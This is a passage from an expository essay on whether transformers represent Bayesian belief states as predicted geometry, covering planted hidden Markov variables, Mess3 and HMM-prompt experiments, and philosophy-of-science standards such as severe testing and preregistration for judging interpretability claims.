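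The eight directions acted as hidden states arranged in a ring. At each token, the process stayed in its current state with probability 0.95 or moved to one of the two neighbouring states, with probability 0.025 each, so it remained in a state for 20 tokens on average. The text still read more or less like ordinary web text.

One detail makes the exact belief computable. For every new token, the teacher processed the earlier text again without steering, so the next token depended only on the visible text and the current state. Let $P_j(x_t)$ be the probability that the teacher writes token $x_t$ after that text when steered in direction $j$. The belief then follows the usual HMM update,

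$$b_t(j) \propto \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}\,P_j(x_t),$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. An ideal observer can calculate this by running the teacher eight times at each position, once for each direction.

A typical token gives about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state. A stay of 20 tokens in one state therefore gives about 1 to 2 nats, while identifying one of eight equally likely states takes 2.08 nats. Even the ideal observer identified the current state only 76.2 percent of the time.

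Jerpelea trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text and fitted linear probes from its residual stream to the ideal observer's belief. The probe on the best layer reached an R² of 0.49 on new documents. The probe's top-ranked state was the true one 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

Most of this success does not depend on the ring. A control model, trained on text with the same eight directions but where the state could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. It could recognize each state from its effect on the text without having learned which states were neighbours. The remaining difference of 0.08 might reflect learning the ring.

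That difference disappeared when Jerpelea used only the tokens before each document's first change of state. This is expected, because knowing the neighbours should help most just after a change. The result also makes it less likely that the control model scored lower merely because the ring documents were unfamiliar. But he trained only one model of each kind, and two models trained on identical text might also differ by a few hundredths.

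### A ring that came from leftover context

Jerpelea also examined how the model arranges the eight states. He averaged the residual stream over all tokens written in each state to get one point per state. In layers 9 to 11, the points formed a circle in the correct order when projected onto the first two principal components.

He realized that this circle could be an artifact. Just after a change from state 2 to state 3, most of the recent text still comes from state 2. The average vector for each state therefore includes some of its neighbours' vectors, even if the model doesn't represent the ring. Suppose the eight states have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and each measured average is 80 percent the state's own vector and 10 percent each neighbour's. As in the example with the seasons, the averages then split into waves around the ring, with relative sizes of 0.94, 0.80, 0.66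 and 0.60 from slowest to fastest. PCA finds the largest wave first, and the slowest is the largest, so PCA would show a perfect circle.

To remove leftover context, Jerpelea recalculated the averages using only tokens before the first change of state. The circle vanished from the first two components. He then looked for it in other directions by fitting

$$\mu_i \approx u\cos\frac{2\pi i}{8} + v\sin\frac{2\pi i}{8},$$

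where $\mu_i$ is the average for state $i$, and $u$ and $v$ are vectors chosen to give the best fit. In layer 11, this circle explained 38 percent of the variance among the eight averages. Eight states can form a ring in 2,520 different orders, and the true order gave the best fit of them all. In both control models (the one with free jumps and another trained on unsteered text), the true order ranked near the middle.

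The true order would rank first out of 2,520 by chance about once in 2,520 tries, or at most once in 210 if Jerpelea picked the best of the model's 12 layers. The ring is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but it is faint, because the true order explains only nine percentage points more of the variance than the average order does. The average order explains 2/7 of the variance, or 29 percent, because the eight averages span at most seven dimensions once they are centred at zero, and the circle uses two of them.

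Jerpelea interprets the faint ring as a geometry of concepts, separate from the geometry of beliefs. The ring could also be a consequence of the beliefs. An observer cannot be sure that no change has happened yet, so it always gives some probability to the neighbours of the most likely state. If the model stores this belief linearly, the average activation for each state will shift towards those of its neighbours. Leftover context would have the same effect. One could test this explanation by subtracting the belief probe's predictions from the activations and fitting the circle again. On either interpretation, the model must have learned which states are neighbours.

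Planting a variable can thus confirm that a transformer learns a weak hidden variable from realistic text while learning everything else in it. It doesn't show whether ordinary text has variables that behave like the planted one. Jerpelea also did not intervene on the new model, so there is no evidence yet that the model uses the ring or the belief to predict tokens.

### Prompts from a known source

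The remaining approach tests an existing language model on data whose source is known. Sarfati and colleagues did this with their lists of normally distributed numbers. Llama-3.2-1B needed about 100 numbers before its predictions matched the distribution. Besides the curve for different means, its vectors formed a second curve for different spreads, roughly at right angles to the first.

They then changed the source's mean from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to 700. Its predicted spread grew at first and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal.

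By contrast, an ideal observer who assumes that the source never changes would still combine all 1,300 numbers after seeing 300 of the new ones, which gives a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model is not an ideal Bayesian observer under standard assumptions. This conclusion depends on those assumptions, because an observer who expects occasional changes would also discard the old numbers quickly. When the researchers alternated between two distributions in blocks of 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster after later changes, as it should if it were learning that changes are common. Knowing the source is therefore not enough to determine the posterior, which also depends on what the model expects before it sees the data.

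The same caution applies to another negative result. The researchers tried to predict the vector for any combination of mean and spread by adding the shift along one curve to the shift along the other, but this failed. The theory of factored representations does not require this method to work, because it concerns parts of a process about which an observer can hold independent beliefs. Here the beliefs are linked, because the mean is less certain when the spread is wider.

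An independent reproduction, posted online in May 2026, recovered the curves, the response to the change of source and the advantage of steering along the curve. Two secondary results about probes (linear classifiers) were less robust. Sarfati and colleagues had trained probes for nine means from 300 to 700, and reported that the weights for means of 300 and 400 could be used to closely estimate those for 350. In the reproduction, these estimates were much less accurate, even with the original code. The original paper also reports that the probes' weights span fewer dimensions in the last layer than in the layers just before it. This drop disappeared when the probes were trained with a different algorithm, so it is at least partly a result of the original training method.

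### Hidden Markov models as prompts

The prediction from Mess3 carries over most directly when the prompt comes from an HMM. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) had reported that language models make near-optimal predictions on such prompts. Dai and colleagues extended this to 12 models and 75 HMMs, then examined the internal activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. After 2,048 tokens from a three-state HMM, a linear probe at layer 20 showed the predicted triangle with a noisy fractal-like pattern. Nobody had trained Qwen on this HMM, so it had to infer the process from the prompt.

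To test whether the model uses this belief, Dai and colleagues replaced its vector at the last position with the vector from another sequence. In most layers, the prediction changed to match the other sequence's belief. Replacing only the part of the vector that the probe depends on also worked. In the first three layers, however, even replacing the whole vector failed when the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy. Later layers can still collect the original tokens from earlier positions, which would explain why these changes had no lasting effect.

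In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the belief well, but replacing the vector never produced the right prediction. Dai and colleagues count this as a belief that the model stores but does not use. A simpler explanation is that OLMo-2-1B performs poorly on this task, as they report. Replacing the vector after the last layer just gives the model's own prediction for the other sequence, as with the swaps in Markovian Circuit Tracing. OLMo-2-1B's failure is therefore weak evidence about how a model that predicts well uses its beliefs.

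Dai and colleagues also compared the true belief with the internal quantities of rival methods. Swapping in the prediction of a linear n-gram model with a four-token window had a stronger effect than swapping in the quantities from the other approximate methods. When the hidden state changed slowly, Qwen's own predictions matched the linear n-gram model's by the 64th token, but still differed from those of the other methods after 4,096 tokens. They conclude that language models approximate the belief from a limited window of tokens instead of updating it step by step.

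The match in predictions is better evidence for this than the swaps are. The swaps are biased towards the n-gram account because its "belief" is already a list of next-token scores, which is closer to the model's output than a belief about hidden states. A fairer test would use two prompts with the same recent tokens but different earlier ones, chosen so that the exact belief differs. A model limited to a window of recent tokens would make the same prediction for both, while one that carries a belief forward would make different predictions.

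## What counts as a confirmed prediction

Researchers who find a predicted shape in a trained network usually count it as evidence for the theory behind the prediction. Their argument has four steps:

1. If the theory is true, a network trained on a given process will show a certain geometry.
2. The trained network shows that geometry.
3. The geometry would be unlikely if the theory were false.
4. The match therefore supports the theory.

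By Bayes' rule, finding the geometry $G$ multiplies the odds in favour of the theory $T$ by

$$\frac{P(G \mid T)}{P(G \mid \text{not } T)}.$$

If a prediction would match the measurement 90% of the time when the theory is true and 1% of the time when it is false, a match multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 90. The odds would rise by only an eighth if the prediction would match 80% of the time even when the theory is false.

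### Assumptions that can take the blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can only test a hypothesis together with other assumptions. A failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem holist underdetermination.

The prediction of a belief triangle depends on at least four assumptions: training brought the network close to optimal prediction, the network stores beliefs linearly, the researchers derived the shape from a suitable generator, and they looked in the right layer. Adam Shai told Filan that computational mechanics does not determine how or where a network should store its beliefs. If the triangle had been missing, an error in any of the four assumptions could have explained its absence.

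Something similar happened with the Random-Random-XOR process, whose belief geometry did not appear in any single layer. Shai said in the same interview that the researchers had not been looking for this result and that the theory explained it in hindsight. The explanation is that the last layer needs only the next-token prediction, but this does not explain why the geometry was also missing from each earlier layer on its own.

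Simplex later revised another assumption, that beliefs must lie in a simplex. It now allows any convex set, a shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points, such as the disc for the Bloch Walk. Simplex gives theoretical reasons for this change rather than a failed experiment.

Karl Popper considered a repair to a theory ad hoc if it removed one difficulty but had no other testable consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). Neither change is ad hoc by this standard. If the last layer drops distinctions because next-token training does not need them, training the model to predict several tokens at once should bring some of them back. Allowing a wider class of shapes led to the prediction of a disc, which Riechers and colleagues then found. However, the claim that activations form some convex set rules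 out very little, so a risky prediction has to specify the shape for a particular process.

Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, gives an example of a worse kind of repair. An alleged psychic fails to see a drawing in a sealed envelope, then says the power does not work while sceptical scientists are watching. The equivalent here would be to explain every failed linear probe by saying that the network must store its beliefs nonlinearly. A network can do this, as the transformer with hand-set weights shows, but anyone who accepts this excuse after every failure no longer has a testable claim about linear storage.

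Small HMMs let researchers check most of the other assumptions separately. They can compare the network's loss with the lowest possible loss, work out the smallest generator and search every layer. If these checks revealed no other problem and the triangle was still missing, the assumption of linear storage would be the most likely to be wrong. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss or the generator for ordinary text, so a failed search in a language model is only weak evidence against the theory.

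### How close is close enough

A probe error of 0.0004 can't be judged a pass or a fail until someone specifies what error would count against the theory. Mayo describes how a prize committee judged Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Fresnel had measured the fringes outside the shadow of a straight edge 125 times. His theory was off by no more than a hundredth of a millimetre in 115 cases, two hundredths in six cases, three hundredths in three cases and five hundredths in one. In Mayo's reading, these results impressed the committee because a wrong theory would have produced larger errors more often.

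By the same reasoning, the Mess3 error of 0.0004 is meaningful because it is far below the error a probe would make with only the latest token. For the attention circuit, Piotrowski and colleagues mostly used side-by-side plots, which do not allow this comparison.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned about relying on pictures. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Earlier tests had shown that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after researchers randomized the network's weights, and that the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The maps looked right because edges look important to people. Leavitt and Morcos blamed the problem on missing null hypotheses, a lack of measurement and the freedom to select convincing examples.

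Whether a prediction counts as confirmed can depend on the choice of threshold. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, the probe error eventually rose during a run of 100 million training steps. That would have refuted a prediction, registered before the run, that the error would keep falling. A prediction that the error would stay below some small value might have survived. Both are reasonable ways to state that the network approaches Bayesian beliefs.

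Some researchers now decide beforehand what will count as confirmation. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a geometric prediction about holonomy in Gemma. Holonomy is the amount a direction turns when carried around a closed loop. The preregistration set the smallest difference that would matter and based the verdict on where the confidence interval fell relative to it. The result was the opposite of the prediction the study was meant to support.

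*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which concerns the rules that survive pretraining, adds a third verdict to pass and failure. A prediction is unscoreable if a measuring instrument or an intervention fails its own validity check. The registration also named results that would refute the hypotheses. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. A third group of predictions was not refuted, but the evidence was thin because one instrument passed its check in only one of three training runs.

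This scoring is a practical answer to Duhem's problem. Researchers decide in advance which supporting assumptions they will check, and a prediction counts as failed only if those checks pass. For Mess3, a suitable check would be whether the loss is within a stated distance of the minimum.

### Before the data, without the data, or fitted to them

Popper held that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky. His favourite example was the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers tested Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight by a specific amount that nobody before him would have expected. Shai and colleagues similarly describe the Mess3 fractal as an a priori prediction that experiment then confirmed.

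John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes denied that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis came first. Keynes thought that predictions seem special only because a hypothesis proposed before seeing the data usually has other grounds, which provide the extra support. The fractal prediction had such grounds, since Marzen and Crutchfield had introduced Mess3 in 2017 and the formula for updating beliefs is older still. On Keynes's view, the match would support the theory just as well if someone had first noticed the fractal in a transformer and later derived it from the HMM.

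The philosopher John Worrall took a position between these two. He asked whether the theorist needed the fact to construct the theory. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but he did not use it to construct general relativity, so it still supported the theory. The circle of months supports the theory of Karkada and colleagues in the same way. Researchers had already seen circles in language models, but the explanation starts from word counts in Wikipedia, not from measurements of the models. By contrast, Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale for years in GPT-2 after the ordinary scale had failed, so the good fit on the new scale gives little support to their theory.

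The attention circuit is a mixed case. Piotrowski and colleagues had already seen attention decay when they chose the assumption that leads to it, so by Worrall's standard the decay gives that assumption little independent support. The failure of one-head models at $x = 0.5$ is stronger evidence, because their derivation did not depend on having seen it.

Worrall also discussed theories that leave a number to be measured. The wave theory of light, for example, does not determine the wavelength of sodium's yellow light. Physicists can calculate it from the fringes in a two-slit experiment, but those fringes support the calculated wavelength only if there are separate reasons to believe that light is a wave. Once physicists have fixed the wavelength, they can test the whole theory with a one-slit experiment.

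A linear probe also has parameters that must be fitted to the data, because the theory does not specify where the triangle lies in the network's 64 dimensions. The Mess3 probe fits 195 parameters and has to place 88,572 pasts correctly, so nearly all of the pattern still tests the theory. The probe on the joined layers for Random-Random-XOR fits more than a thousand parameters to place 36 belief states, so much less of that match can count as a prediction.

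Predicting a shape in advance keeps the theorist from fitting the theory to the result, but it does not restrain the experimenter. Mayo quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's point that in a true prediction the theorist does not know the experimental result, but the experimenter knows the theoretical one. Even if the theory has no adjustable parts, an experimenter who knows that a fractal should appear can train for longer, try another layer or change the penalty on the probe until it does.

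### Would a false theory pass?

For Mayo, when a hypothesis was proposed and how it was constructed matter only as signs of how severe its test was. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Her example is the average exam score of a class, calculated from the students' scores. The same scores are used to construct the hypothesis and to support it, yet the test could hardly be more severe, because a wrong average would not fit the scores.

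Measurements of a single network can strongly support a claim about that network. Shai and colleagues (2026) found that 11 components explain 95 percent of the variance in a trained transformer's activations, and those activations are excellent evidence for that number. The conclusion that transformers prefer factored representations is more general, so it needs tests that a network without this preference would fail.

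A new prediction can still be easy to confirm. Two examples are the predicted right angles between concept vectors in Gemma and the predicted directions of the value-output vectors for Mess3.

Searching also makes a test easier to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Mayo's example of a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A researcher who probes 28 layers faces the same problem. If each layer has a 5 percent chance of a false match and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 76 percent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 percent.

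Mess3 is a severe test of whether the network learned to predict the process well, because a network that ignored the past would not produce the fractal. But it only weakly tests whether the network tracks what it needs to predict the whole future, because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities already determine the belief. The random walks on a grid test this better.

Comparing two rival geometries makes a test more severe, but the one that fits better may still be wrong. Pierre Duhem held that there are no crucial experiments in science (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pierre Duhem*). Ruling out one theory establishes another only if no third theory would fit, and researchers rarely have a complete list of the possible theories. For instance, the Bloch Walk experiment ruled out a classical model with a three-token memory, but not a larger HMM that approximates the disc.

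### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Many explanations may pass even a very strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that leads from input to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, which gives 45,543 explanations in all.

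They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might carry them out. They tested each place with the kind of swaps Geiger and colleagues use. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 places in total.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates did not noticeably reduce it further.

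The difficulty is probably smaller for predicted geometry than these counts suggest. Apart from the noise the researchers added, XOR has only four input combinations and a yes-or-no answer, so it is easy to reproduce. The counts also treat circuits that differ by a single connection as separate explanations. A Mess3 network has to produce the right probabilities for tens of thousands of past sequences, which far fewer explanations can match.

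At least two accounts of the one-layer Mess3 model predict the same cloud of points after attention, up to a linear map. The model could be adding up corrections to a probability or adding up evidence on a logarithmic scale. A perfect match to the predicted points would support only the accounts' shared claim that attention adds one vector per past token and shrinks it by a fixed factor at each step.

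Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state this kind of limit openly by naming the quantity they are estimating, the interventions their claim covers and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the evidence. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. For belief geometry, part of the equivalence class is already explicit, because the theory predicts a shape only up to a linear map.

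Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or control a model. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno made the debate between such pragmatic approaches and more ambitious ones a theme of their *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. A pragmatic approach suits someone who wants to steer a model's answers about birth years. It is less satisfying for a theory about what training produces, because rival accounts of the same network may lead to different predictions about the next one.

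### Proposed standards

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a valid mechanistic explanation. Such an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions. The argument from optimal prediction does not meet this definition because it derives what a network must distinguish without describing any steps. The derived attention circuit comes much closer to meeting it. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), adds that explanations outside the definition can still be valuable. It also suggests that the significance levels researchers use may be much too weak.

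Other proposals come from statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against meaningful alternatives. By this standard, beating an untrained network is "a very low bar". *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns against relying on a single, unstable estimate of a circuit. The same concern applies to findings from a single trained network, such as the late rise in probe error for Mess3.

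*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. It suggests measuring how much of a model's behaviour a proposed circuit explains, with a statistic similar to R² in regression, and correcting for multiple comparisons when testing thousands of neurons at once. The measure would also need a baseline, because probes can score above chance even on networks with random weights.

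Without preregistration, readers usually cannot tell a prediction from an explanation written after the results. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI venues do not require preregistration and argues that they should. Researchers in other fields generally recommend it, although it can add stress and make projects longer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also recommends it for behavioural studies of AI agents, where researchers can stop collecting data when the result looks good, switch to another outcome or report only some results. Researchers studying the internal geometry of transformers can do the same.

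A registered prediction is a poor test of a theory if it was derived incorrectly. Simplex preregistered how many attention heads a model would need for two combined Mess3 processes, but one of the cases it listed is impossible for Mess3, and for another it predicted more heads than the formula requires. It would help if researchers registered the derivation too, so that others could check that the prediction follows from it.

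Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues have organized *Interpretability as a Science* (2026), a workshop on the foundations of the field, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 11 December. Four of the seven organizers also wrote the position paper by Joshi and colleagues. The programme lists contributions by Emneby, Yocum and Allen, who compared the two probes on the Mess3 network, and by a group that includes Riechers and Shai.

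### Small models as evidence

Nearly all the severe tests of predicted geometry use very small models, mostly for practical reasons. Researchers can calculate the right answer, run every possible input and change one property of the process at a time. Shai, who used to work in neuroscience, compared this to studying a mental ability in rats by finding the simplest task that still requires it.

He described one such task to Filan. A transformer learns two processes with the same hidden structure but different symbols, one using A and B and the other X and Y. If the network recognizes the common structure, it should predict well on sequences that mix all four symbols, even though it has never seen them together, and the two belief geometries should line up. If it does not, the geometries may lie at right angles. A network that predicted the mixed sequences well but whose geometries did not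 line up would count against the theory.

The first objection to small models is their size. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that all their tests used similarly small examples, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai also told Filan that the smallest generator of all the text on the internet would be far larger than the residual stream of any existing model. A language model therefore cannot store the full belief geometry as the Mess3 network does, and has to compress it in some way that the Mess3 result does not show.

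Large networks may also depend more on accidents of training. In *Interpretability*, a talk about research at Anthropic, Batson (2026) compares trained networks to biological systems, which are full of quirks that reflect how they evolved. Batson says that researchers still have no strong theory of how data, architecture and optimization together produce the structures they find.

Riechers replies to the argument from size that the theory at least indicates where the simple picture should break down, so researchers know where to look. Factored representations are one proposal for what happens there. In the experiment with five hidden factors, they reduced 242 dimensions to about ten. But the researchers had built those factors into the data, and nobody knows whether ordinary text divides into factors as neatly.

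Méloux and colleagues faced the opposite objection, that the problems they found in tiny networks might disappear in large ones. They answered that anyone who believes this should show why. The same demand applies to successes in tiny networks, so anyone who expects the belief triangle to have a counterpart in large models should explain what would preserve it.

Small models are better for refuting general claims than for confirming them. If a theory covers every transformer that predicts nearly optimally, one such transformer that contradicts it is enough to refute it, however small the model or simple the process. A match in a small model supports the theory for similar models, but less so as the models become less similar. Researchers could measure that decline by making the residual stream narrower than the ten dimensions needed to represent five factors, and registering beforehand which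 beliefs the network will fail to represent first.
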